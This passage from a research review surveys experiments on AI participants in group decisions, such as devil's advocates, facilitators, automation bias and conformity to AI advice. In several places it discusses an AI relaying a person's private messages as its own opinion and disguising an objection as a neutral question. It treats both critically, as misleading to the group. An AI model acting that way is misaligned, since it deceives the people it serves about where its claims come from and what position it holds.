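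The groups decided whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The seniors read that they were responsible for the company's stability, and the junior read that juniors must prove themselves through bold decisions. As intended, most seniors preferred the safe option and most juniors preferred the risky one.

Every group made one decision with an AI and one without. In 12 groups, an AI based on GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other 12, the junior could send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which messages came from the junior.

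| Juniors' averages | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and less marginalised, but hardly changed psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it. One junior said that, with the AI dissenting too, "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." Another said the AI's objections made the discussion more fluid and led them to reconsider the seniors' view.

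Relaying the junior's messages made things worse, although it was supposed to protect the junior. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one explained that its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. This did the junior no harm when the AI had made up the counterargument itself, but when it was relaying a message, the junior watched the seniors dismiss the junior's own opinion and couldn't defend it without revealing the source. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One junior complained that the AI had phrased the idea too formally.

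On the hiring committee, relaying Omar's doubts would have two further faults. It would barely hide him, because if only Omar watched B's trial lesson and the AI objects to how B handled it, Ruth will know where the objection came from. It would also misreport the evidence by presenting Omar's doubts as the AI's own judgement and implying that he had none. The AI could instead encourage Omar to raise the matter himself, or ask in front of both of them whether anything in the lesson worried anyone.

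### Reconciling the papers

Several papers from the same project seem to disagree. The experiment found that relaying messages decreased psychological safety, while *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that relaying them increases it. That paper describes the system before anyone had tested it, so its claim was a hope.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 people in 12 groups who had only the counterarguments. They are almost certainly half of the larger study's 96 participants, because the juniors' average for psychological safety with the AI, and the spread around it, match to two decimal places. The smaller paper reports a slight rise in safety, from 3.67 to 4.08, while the larger one reports a slight fall, from 4.25 to 4.08. Neither change was significant. The starting figures differ because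 the smaller paper uses the 12 juniors' own scores from the discussion without an AI, while the larger one averages the scores of all 24 juniors.

If the 24 averaged 4.25 and these 12 averaged 3.67, the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83. Those are the juniors whose messages the AI later relayed, which means their sense of safety fell from about 4.83 to 3.17, a steeper drop than it appears from the table.

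The papers also describe the seniors differently. The earlier one reports that the counterarguments significantly raised their satisfaction, while the later one calls their experience stable. Seniors' ratings of the outcome rose from 5.72 to 6.19, about half the gain among juniors, whose ratings rose from 4.08 to 4.96.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeats the claim that relaying increased participation, but this claim needs the most caution. The juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed more characters, but this increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in psychological safety is much better supported, though it too comes from only 12 juniors.

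About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Lee and Lee conclude that neither form of AI support was enough to change the outcome. One junior thought that if the result would be the same anyway, the group might as well save effort and decide without the AI. But neither task had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have listened. It measured how dissent feels to the people involved. Only Chiang's experiment can provide some evidence about accuracy.

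### Outvoted by two AIs

A group can freely ignore a devil's advocate that has no vote. Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when AIs can outvote a person. Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025) describes the procedure. Each of 175 engineering students worked on a bridge with two AI teammates, called Alex and Taylor, over 30 trials. In each trial, the student and the two AIs each proposed a change to the bridge, then voted separately on the proposals. The majority's choice went ahead, and the student saw whether it had made the bridge better or worse.

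The researchers controlled the votes so that the AIs sometimes agreed with the student and sometimes outvoted the student. They also varied how good the AIs were. Students who lost a vote showed no strong negative emotions if the AIs' choice turned out well. But their self-confidence did not consistently reflect whether the team's choice had been better or worse than their own.

A single AI that was often wrong significantly harmed the team's performance. Majority voting can produce this effect. Suppose a person and two AIs judge independently and vote between two options. If the person is right 70% of the time and each AI 80%, the majority is right 86% of the time. If one AI is instead right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 67% of the time, which is worse than the person alone.

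Hu's students found out after every vote whether the AIs had been right, which probably made losing easier to accept. Ruth would get no such result. The students were also designing a bridge in a simulation, and they had no colleagues or pupils to answer to.

### Whether people discount or resent an AI's dissent

The main objection to a dissenting AI is that people will either ignore it or resent it. Lee's experiment shows that they can ignore it. One senior said the AI was useful as a trigger at first but easier to ignore as the discussion went on. Seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position as the consensus shifted, which made it less credible. This was a fair reason to discount its opinion, as with any devil's advocate, but the seniors seem to have ignored its questions too.

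People can be influenced by an AI they don't respect, however. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* traced how a team's language changed after each remark by an AI assistant. Teams took up its words and changed what they talked about, even when they knew it was unhelpful and did not trust it. A dissenting AI could therefore draw a team's attention to a fact that matters, but it could also distract the team by repeatedly mentioning things that don't. Dissent can also make people less sure without changing their minds. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who consulted a panel of AIs became more confident when the panel was unanimous and less confident when it was split.

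There is some evidence of resentment, but not mainly against the AI. Chiang's most accurate groups gave their teammates lower ratings. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 905 people did not know that some of their teammates were AIs. Those AIs were either supportive or contrarian in manner, and the contrarian ones lowered psychological safety, so contradiction can make people uneasy even when they don't know it comes from a machine. Lee's counterarguments, which everyone knew came from an AI, did not lower psychological safety. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that disclosing the AI made the difference, but they don't support hiding what the AI is to make its dissent more effective.

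The evidence on the other side is one modest and uncertain gain in accuracy. It shows that discomfort and better decisions can go together, so complaints about a dissenting AI don't prove that it is failing. But it doesn't show that an AI can persuade decision-makers who have already made up their minds, because Chiang's groups only had to doubt a model that none of them had built or spoken for. Lee's seniors had to give up a choice they had argued for in front of a junior, and they mostly didn't.

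### Dissent on instruction and dissent from evidence

The AIs in Chiang's and Lee's experiments disagreed because they were told to. They would have opposed the other answer just as readily, and Chiang's participants knew this from the start. The results are therefore much better evidence about using an AI as a devil's advocate than about an AI that has read the files, ranked A first and asks why the others prefer B.

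Some studies come closer to that case. Zheng's essay-ranking AI defended its own scores, but the study had no comparison committee without the AI. Hu's AIs made proposals and voted for them, but the researchers controlled when the AIs would outvote the student. The reported procedure also doesn't include a step where the AIs argue for their proposals.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people answering questions with AIs that gave answers of their own. Together, the teams and AIs did better than either did alone. Over 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer, the teams missed 3.7% of their chances to adopt a correct one and followed a misleading one 1.5% of the time. They did far worse when they had started with a wrong answer and an AI agreed with it, missing 60.7% of the chances to correct themselves. A correct dissenter may therefore fail to change the group's answer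 if another AI supports the mistake.

When two AIs disagreed, their stated confidence was a poor way for teams to choose between them. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that teams who relied on it were right 54.5% of the time, though this covers only about 11 cases. The questions had definite answers, which people who know the subject can often check, unlike a prediction of who will teach better.

None of these experiments compared the two kinds of dissent directly. Researchers could do so by adapting Nemeth's method and having an AI make the same objections, word for word, to every group. They would tell half the groups that the AI had reached its ranking alone in the silent step, and the other half that it had been instructed to oppose them. The task would need a right answer, so that the researchers could see whether groups that took the AI more seriously also chose better. They would also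 have to include cases in which the AI's ranking was wrong, because people may find it harder to ignore a mistaken AI if they believe it is sincere.

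## Experiments in which the AI asks questions and gathers information

An AI can also help a group by asking people what they know, without arguing for anything. In theory, a question helps when its answer could change the choice, but only if people answer it and the group uses their answers. Researchers have mostly tested this with hidden profile tasks, where each member holds facts that the others lack.

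### A facilitator that knew whom to ask

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of three strangers choose among three candidates for a professorship in an online text chat. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as publications, teaching and funding, each rated average, good or exceptional. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two more that nobody else saw. The best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Participants had to show they understood this rule before they could start.

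| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member's sheet favoured a different candidate. Member 1 was right to favour A but could not have shown it. Once Members 1 and 2 pool their ratings, A and B are tied at three each, and A moves ahead only when Member 3 mentions A's collaborations.

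The facilitator ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. It had none of the ratings, but it had information about which member held which attributes, so it could ask Member 3 about collaborations. In 46 groups it wrote to the whole chat. In another 46, each member had a private facilitator that had this information only for that member. The last 46 groups had no facilitator.

After each new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. The facilitator wrote only if the highest score was above 70.

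| Intervention | What raised its score | What the message contained |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics running at once, or people repeating themselves | How many exceptional, good and average ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate |
| Nudge | Somebody silent for eight to ten messages, or making only general remarks | A friendly request to that person for information or a response |
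| Devil's advocate | Quick agreement without discussion of alternatives | The current favourite, and reasons for a rival |

All three scores dropped when the discussion had just begun or when a similar intervention had appeared recently. Messages had to stay under 75 words. If somebody posted while GPT-5 was drafting a message, the system discarded the draft and started again from the latest conversation.

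Without a facilitator, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, pooling both kinds, is about 7 to 41 percentage points.

The facilitator brought out a little more information. Unfacilitated groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six ratings of A that only one member held, compared with 2.3 when the facilitator wrote to everyone and 1.9 when it wrote privately. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant. Members did not ask one another for information more often, but they sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate.

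To see whether the extra information explains the better choices, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group could have identified A from their own sheet and everything the others had mentioned. The table combines their counts.

| Members who could have identified A | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups chose A (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
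| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Facilitated groups did better in both rows. If the groups that received messages addressed to everyone had used their information no better than the unfacilitated groups, about 36% of them would have chosen A. By this estimate, having more informed members accounts for only three of the 24 percentage points gained. The estimate is rough because the facilitator also affected which groups ended up well informed.

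Most of the gain therefore came from how groups used their information, or from agreeing more often. A group in which two members voted for A and one for B counted as a failure, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. So some of the gain could have come from a third member joining two who were already right, which would make no difference on a committee that decides by majority. Luck also contributed, since six of the 11 facilitated groups in which nobody had seen enough to identify A chose it anyway.

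The experiment tested the three interventions together, so it can't show how much the questions contributed. Nearly everyone with a facilitator received a summary, but only 59% saw a nudge when messages went to the whole group, and only 22% when messages were private. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked that the private one sent each member different messages.

### More facts without better choices

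Alsobay and colleagues got a different result from a larger experiment, in which an AI facilitator encouraged people to contribute and kept a tally of pros and cons. They had 281 groups of five choose one of three imaginary cities to host an international sporting event. The 30 facts about the cities covered topics such as weather, transport and tourism. When bad points were subtracted from good ones, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts on each member's own sheet made Myloria look best.

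Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw a single message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The rest had either an untrained human facilitator or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

GPT-4o got people to share more information. Groups it facilitated mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of unfacilitated groups. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages ("Red, we haven't heard from you"), while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

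The extra facts did not lead to better choices. Eldoron won in 31% of unfacilitated groups, 21% of those that saw the opening message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o. These differences were not statistically significant.

Groups chose Eldoron less often than the facts they mentioned favoured it. If groups had added up the good and bad points they discussed, Eldoron would have won in 60% of unfacilitated groups and 63% of those with GPT-4o. The additional facts therefore hardly changed which city the discussion favoured. Most of the groups that could have worked out the answer from their own discussion would have had to abandon the city they started with. The groups' choices were much more closely related to the facts about Myloria than to the facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept focusing on the city that had looked best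 on their own sheets.

People rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it, but more distracting. One person said its message reminded them to start sharing more, while another felt singled out. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators, so people had more to read in a ten-minute discussion.

### Asking without integrating the answers

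If groups collect facts but don't use them, an AI that asks questions may also need to put the answers together. Hsu's master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (2026), tested the two functions separately. Three people and one AI worked on a hidden profile task in LINE, a messaging app. Depending on the condition, the AI asked for information, integrated what people had said, did both, or stayed silent.

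| | AI did not integrate | AI integrated |
|---|---|---|
| AI did not ask | Most accurate decisions and greatest sense of autonomy | People found it helpful, but it drew out too little information to improve decisions |
| AI asked | More unshared facts, but worse decisions, less satisfaction and less autonomy | Recovered part of what asking alone had cost |

Hsu's explanation is that the questions gave people more to keep in mind without helping them use it. For example, Omar might answer three questions about B's trial lesson while Ruth is still comparing exam results. Each answer could be useful, but somebody has to work out which candidate it favours and by how much. An AI that only integrates information has the opposite problem, because it can summarise only what people have already said.

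The combined AI still did not beat the silent one. This result counts against the assumption that sensible questions from an AI can do no harm. People have to stop what they are doing to answer, and they may feel that the AI is running the discussion.

Hsu lists the influence of initially correct preferences as a limitation. If a member already favours the right option, the group may choose it by listening to that person, whatever the AI does, so having a few more such members in the silent condition could make the AI's silence seem more effective than it is. Hsu also lists the timing of the AI's interventions and the measurement of cognitive load as limitations, so the explanation about mental effort is less certain than the finding that asking brought out more facts.

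### When the AI has facts of its own

The facilitators above had no facts about the options, but an AI member usually has some. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, varied how much the AI knew. Their 215 participants worked in 81 teams on a version of Schulz-Hardt's task, in which a team chooses a pilot from four candidates. Participants memorised their own facts for ten minutes, then met face to face for up to half an hour.

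Of these teams, 25 had three people and no AI. Another 28 had three people and Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that had all 40 facts about the candidates. The last 28 had two people and Alex, which had the facts the third person would have had. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team and told people that it had relevant information, but not how much. People consulted it by typing on a laptop.

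Teams with the fully informed Alex chose the best candidate more often than teams without an AI. They were also more willing to abandon their initial preferences. In 10 of these 28 teams, two members initially preferred the same candidate, but the team chose another. This happened in at most two of the 25 teams without an AI.

The partly informed Alex made no such difference. Eight of its 28 teams (29%) chose correctly, compared with seven of the 25 human teams (28%). All eight had a member who preferred the right candidate before the discussion. Yet the teams with this Alex discussed more information per person than any of the others.

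Zercher and colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether people could confirm what Alex told them. When Alex had all the facts, each was also known to at least one person on the team, who could vouch for it. When Alex had only the missing member's facts, some of them were known to nobody else, and people questioned its answers more than twice as often (an average of 0.90 times per person, compared with 0.35). The University of Mannheim's summary of the study, *AI as a Team Member*, reports that teams often rejected these contributions.

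Other differences could also explain this result. The fully informed Alex recommended the right candidate, so teams could succeed by adopting its recommendation without using its facts. The partly informed Alex recommended a wrong candidate, so people had reason to doubt its advice even though its facts were true. Its teams also had one fewer person. The experiment can't show how much each difference mattered.

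The hiring committee's AI is in much the same position as the partly informed Alex. It has two facts in favour of A from an appendix that neither Ruth nor Omar has opened. Zercher's students could check Alex only against their memories, but Ruth and Omar can look at the appendix, so the AI should give them the page number with each fact. It should also say which files it has read and that it did not see the trial lesson, so that they know its ranking rests on only part of the evidence.

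The AI also needs the facts that other group members have. The experiment varied what Alex knew, but not whether it asked people what they knew. A partly informed AI might do better than Alex did if it collected the missing facts and then revised its recommendation.

### Questions that come too late

A useful question can lose its value if the group has already used up its time or made up its mind. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025) explored one version of this problem with 15 employees of a global technology company. Each employee provided a recording of a real meeting and watched how an AI might have intervened in it.

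The AI asked a question in two situations. If the meeting had no clear goal after five minutes, it asked what success would look like. If the discussion seemed to have drifted from its goal, it named the current topic and asked, "Does the current discussion align well with the meeting goal?" People could vote to discuss the question, agree but carry on, or reply that they were on track.

Chen and colleagues interviewed employees about replayed meetings. The employees said clear goals helped them see when a meeting had gone off course. They thought the AI's questions would prompt immediate reflection and action but could interrupt the conversation. These interviews can't show whether such questions improve decisions.

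The AI asks both kinds of question only after something has gone wrong. On the hiring committee, five minutes without a goal is a third of the discussion. By the time the AI notices that Ruth and Omar are judging the candidates by different standards, each may already have defended a choice. The AI could instead ask, before the silent judgement, whether exam results or care for struggling pupils should come first.

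The timing of questions about facts also matters. After the silent step, and before anyone reads out a ranking, the AI could ask Ruth and Omar what each of them knows that the others may not. Before the silent step they can't yet say what they have learned from the files, and after the sharing round they would have to report facts against their own public ranking of B as first. None of these experiments compared asking at that point with asking later.

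An AI can also ask a question a few seconds too late. Córdova and colleagues avoided this by discarding the AI's draft whenever a new message arrived. Their participants typically left 14 seconds between messages, which gave GPT-5 time to finish. In a fast spoken discussion, the same rule could prevent the AI from ever asking a necessary question.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with GPT-5 and GPT-4o are the easiest to compare, because both used facilitators that did not know the answer.

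| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 3 | 5 |
| Starting information | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, one of them the best | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city |
| What the AI knew | Which attributes each member held | Nothing about the options |
| When it wrote | When it judged that a message would help | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed |
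| How to identify the best option | Count exceptional ratings | The group had to weigh the facts |
| What counted as success | All members voted for the best option | Most members reported the best option as the group's choice |
| Success without and with the AI | 32.6% and 56.5% | 31% and 23% |

The difference is probably not due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the results for GPT-4o are compatible with anything from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The interval for GPT-5 starts at a gain of about 7 points. A larger sample might show a small benefit or harm from GPT-4o, but probably not a gain of 24 points on the same task.

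The success rate without an AI doesn't explain the difference either, since it was about a third in both experiments. Starting preferences are a better explanation. In the groups with GPT-5, one member's facts favoured the best candidate and the others had reason to disagree with one another. In the earlier pilot experiment, groups with that pattern did far better than groups that agreed on a wrong candidate. All eight successful teams with the partly informed Alex also had someone who began with the right preference. Asking questions may be more useful for helping a group recognise that one member is right than for helping a group whose members all start out wrong.

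But this can't be the whole explanation, because groups could still succeed from a shared wrong start. Unfacilitated groups chose Eldoron 31% of the time even though everybody's facts favoured Myloria. Córdova and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with members who all lean towards the same wrong candidate. This would show how much their facilitator depended on having a member who leaned the right way.

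Integration may matter just as much. Both facilitators summarised, so the presence of a summary can't explain the difference, but the content of the summaries might. GPT-5 counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was exactly how participants had to identify the best one. A list of pros and cons for Eldoron left people to decide whether good transport mattered more than humid weather. Hsu's results also suggest that asking works better with integration than without it, though they don't show that the combination works better than silence.

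The hiring committee has no agreed rule for combining exam results and trial lessons. Its AI can list who supplied each fact and which candidate it supports, and it can point out that two people are relying on the same report. If the AI announced that A had won by seven points to four, it would be assuming that every fact deserved equal weight, and Ruth might reasonably disagree with that.

The AI's role could also affect how people respond. Hsu's AI joined as a participant, while the other two were facilitators, and people may find persistent questions from a fellow participant more intrusive. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the same broad role and got different results. GPT-5 could choose its questions better because it knew who held which kind of information. A hiring AI could similarly know that only Omar had attended the trial lesson, without knowing what he saw there.

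Better timing may have helped GPT-5 too, because it could keep quiet during a useful exchange, while GPT-4o had to write something every minute and a half. But GPT-5 was also a newer model. To test whether timing mattered, researchers would need to give the same model the same task and vary only the timing of its questions.

### Questions that hide an objection

An AI can ask a question to get information or to object more gently. "How did B's classes do in their exams?" is a request for information if the AI does not know and the answer could affect its ranking. "Has anyone considered exam results?" is an objection if the AI knows that nobody has and thinks that A should therefore come first.

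The experiments mostly blur this distinction. GPT-5 had instructions to make its messages sound natural and not to reveal what type of intervention it was making. The private version could use questions when playing devil's advocate, so a person might have mistaken a deliberate challenge for curiosity about their view. In Chen's study, the AI asked whether a meeting was on track only after detecting that the discussion had drifted, so the question also contained a judgement. Even a sincere question can be useless to the AI that asks it, as in the essay committees, where the answers could not change the AI's scores.

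Disguising an objection as a question can mislead the group. If Omar thinks that the AI wants information, he may answer without realising that it still ranks A first. Ruth may count the AI as undecided. When it later votes for A, both could reasonably feel that it had concealed its position, and they may suspect its real questions as well.

Before asking a question, the AI can list the answers it might get and work out how each would affect its ranking. If no answer would change the ranking or give another member useful information, the AI has an objection and should state it. If it has both an objection and something to find out, it can express both: "I rank A first because B's file has no exam results. Does either of you know how B's classes did?" Omar can then supply the results, or Ruth can explain why she doesn't think they matter.

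## How far people yield to an AI member

Once the AI has said that it ranks A first, Ruth and Omar have to decide how far to let its judgement change theirs. A committee may be safer than a manager working alone, because Ruth can ask Omar whether he has looked at the files himself before he adopts the AI's ranking. But each of them may also assume that the other has checked.

### Groups and individuals

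The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied how people rely on an automated aid in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), using a simulated flight task. The aid monitored for problems and gave instructions, and people could check it against other instruments. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the aid failed to report, and as likely to follow an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed unreported problems.

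In 2023, a year before their devil's advocate experiment, Chiang and colleagues found that groups could do worse than individuals. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* compared groups and individuals who used an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation.

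Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite. They gave 19 logic puzzles, each with four possible answers, to 22 students working alone and to six groups of four (though the paper's error counts imply seven groups). Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. The "AI" was a mock-up that gave prepared answers, 13 right and six wrong, with explanations. Its first nine answers were right, to build trust before the mistakes began.

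Some groups discussed each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw it first. The students working alone finished with 69% of their answers correct, about the same as the AI's 68%. Groups that discussed first finished with 75% and groups that saw the AI's answer first with 79%, but neither was significantly better than the AI.

Natali and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when people started with the right answer, saw a wrong one from the AI and ended up wrong. Groups made this error significantly less often than students working alone, and were not significantly more likely to reject good advice. Yet group members reported more trust in the AI afterwards than those students did, so stated trust was a poor guide to how people handled the AI's mistakes.

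The paper calls discussion with peers the most powerful booster of human performance, but its error counts make this doubtful. In the groups that held a discussion before seeing the AI's answer, combining the members' separate answers gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and seeing the AI's answer and talking for another minute reduced them to 19, a drop about twice as large.

### Why the results conflict

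Nobody can show whether a defendant will reoffend, so a member who doubts the AI has less to support their case than a student who has solved a logic puzzle and can show the others why the answer is right. A divided group may also use the AI's prediction to settle its disagreement, which a person working alone has no need to do. Natali and colleagues note that groups in the reoffending experiment often began their discussions with matters related to the AI's recommendation.

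The flight task shows that being able to check the AI is not enough, since either crew member could have read the other instruments. The students had to attempt every puzzle before they saw the AI's answer, so four people had already worked on each puzzle by then. Each crew member, by contrast, could leave the checking to the aid or to the other person.

The measures also differ. Natali and colleagues counted only cases in which people gave up a right answer. A count of how often people end up agreeing with a wrong AI also includes those who had made the same mistake before seeing its answer. The two counts can rank groups and individuals in opposite orders. In this invented example, the AI is wrong in 100 cases, each with only two possible answers.

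| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the right answer | 60 | 50 |
| Give up the right answer for the AI's | 15 | 10 |
| Start with the AI's wrong answer and keep it | 40 | 50 |
| End up agreeing with the AI | 55 | 60 |

The groups here yield to the AI less often, but agree with its mistakes more often. Groups can start out less accurate than individuals on cases that both the AI and most people get wrong. If each person is right in 40% of such cases, a majority vote of three is right in only 35%. This matters less for puzzles with four answers, because a student who is wrong will often choose a different wrong answer from the AI's.

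The reoffending result probably better predicts how Ruth and Omar will treat the AI's overall ranking, since nobody can prove that A will teach better. The puzzle result may apply better to the facts behind the ranking, which they can look up. They would also avoid the crews' problem by agreeing in advance which of them will check each fact the AI cites against the file.

Natali's experiment, however, had only three or four groups in each arrangement, and its groups may simply have had better puzzle-solvers. An experiment that gave the same people both kinds of task and reported both counts would show how much each difference matters.

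### When several AIs agree

The hiring committee has one AI, but a school could easily add more. *More Isn't Always Better* tested how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs. Its 348 participants worked alone, so the study shows how AIs influence one person, not how a group would handle them.

Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each case, they made a prediction, read the AIs' predictions and explanations, and predicted again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions, and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o put the trees' reasons into words.

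Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. Three AIs helped significantly more than one on the income and dating tasks. On income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table covers cases in which a participant's first prediction differed from that of most of the three AIs. It gives the average share of these cases in which the participant switched to the majority's prediction.

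| | All three AIs agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two against one, majority right | Two against one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People gave up 79% of their correct income predictions when all three AIs disagreed with them, but 40% when one AI agreed. This resembles Asch's finding that people resist a wrong majority better when someone else also disagrees with it.

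But the dissenting AI also made people reject good advice. It made them more cautious but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Within each task, people followed a wrong majority almost as often as a right one, and sometimes more often.

When one of five AIs dissented, the share of cases in which people switched their answers fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The fall from 88% to 74% on the income task was not statistically significant. When the AIs split three to two, people switched in 30% of cases or fewer, and their accuracy did not improve after the advice. One explanation is that they found it hard to reconcile five conflicting opinions.

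The researchers did not control when the AIs disagreed, and models tend to split on difficult cases, where people have good reason to give the majority less weight. To measure the effect of dissent alone, they would need to show the same case to two groups of people, with the dissenting AI included for only one group.

Unanimous agreement among these AIs was weaker evidence than it looked, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases. Some participants treated it as a sign that the AIs were right. One wrote that, after the AI had repeatedly disagreed with them, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Others said they felt pressure to go along.

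For 88 of the participants, the three AIs had human faces, names and a conversational tone. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them. A friendly presentation may still matter in a spoken meeting, which the experiment did not test.

### Yielding on moral questions

People might resist an AI more on moral questions, where it has no obvious expertise. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of the dilemmas, participants heard an answer that went against generally accepted norms.

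One group of participants heard this answer from six people on a video call, all of whom worked for the experimenters. A second group heard it from a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. A third heard the same kind of voice give the answer with a sentence or two of reasons, such as that an option would save more lives. Each participant gave an answer aloud and then entered one on an individual form. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

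The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that gave only answers. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of the human majority, but with about 41 people in each set, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Venerina and colleagues' measure of conformity also has a problem. They describe it as the distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers derived from the control group, and they treat a smaller distance as more conformity. But the AI and the human majority were supposed to contradict the control group, so answers closer to the control group's should mean less conformity. The "predicted" answers may have been the ones participants heard, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

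The difference between spoken and written answers is easier to interpret. Among people who faced the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI give reasons and 0.8% among those who heard it give none. A participant who heard no reasons explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the people on the call exerted normative influence, which led participants to say things they did not accept. With the AI, participants gave the same answers on the form as they had aloud. Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasons may therefore change people's attitudes more deeply and for longer. But participants filled in the form straight after speaking, so the experiment can't show whether any change lasted.

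The human majority gave no reasons, so the experiment also can't show whether an AI's reasons are more persuasive than a person's. Being persuaded by a good reason isn't automation deference, but some people did seem to treat the AI's reasons as a sign of authority. One supposed that the AI had all the moral norms "uploaded" into it and could not depart from them.

If the hiring committee cast its final votes separately, Omar could vote differently from what he had said in front of Ruth. Separate votes would not help if the AI had already persuaded him with a bad argument. He and Ruth would have to find the flaw during the discussion.

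### Persistent and accommodating agents

The AIs in the last two experiments stated their answers and never revised them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied agents that could adapt over many exchanges. They varied how readily the agents adapted.

Each session had 24 participants, a mix of people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the participants worked in random pairs. Both members of a pair saw the same abstract figure, made of seven flat pieces, and described it in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. The people earned more for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group.

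The researchers measured consensus by how similar everyone's sentences were in the last round. Consensus did not simply rise or fall as they added agents.

| Share of AI agents | Consensus |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher than with people alone |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 |

The agents all ran on the same model and described the figure in similar ways from the start. When there were three agents, they tended to adapt to the people. When agents made up a third or more of the group, the people adapted to them more than the reverse. Chen and colleagues suggest that groups reached less consensus when the number of agents was in the middle range because neither side fully adapted to the other.

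The researchers then changed the agents' instructions in groups where agents made up a third of the members. They told persistent agents to keep their descriptions as stable as possible and to avoid adopting a partner's expressions unless these fitted their own interpretation. They told accommodating agents to reuse or imitate their partners' phrasing.

| Agents | Consensus | Influence on ideas relative to influence on wording |
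|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Accommodating | No significant change | 0.342 (43% lower) |
| Persistent | 9.6% lower | 1.304 (118% higher) |

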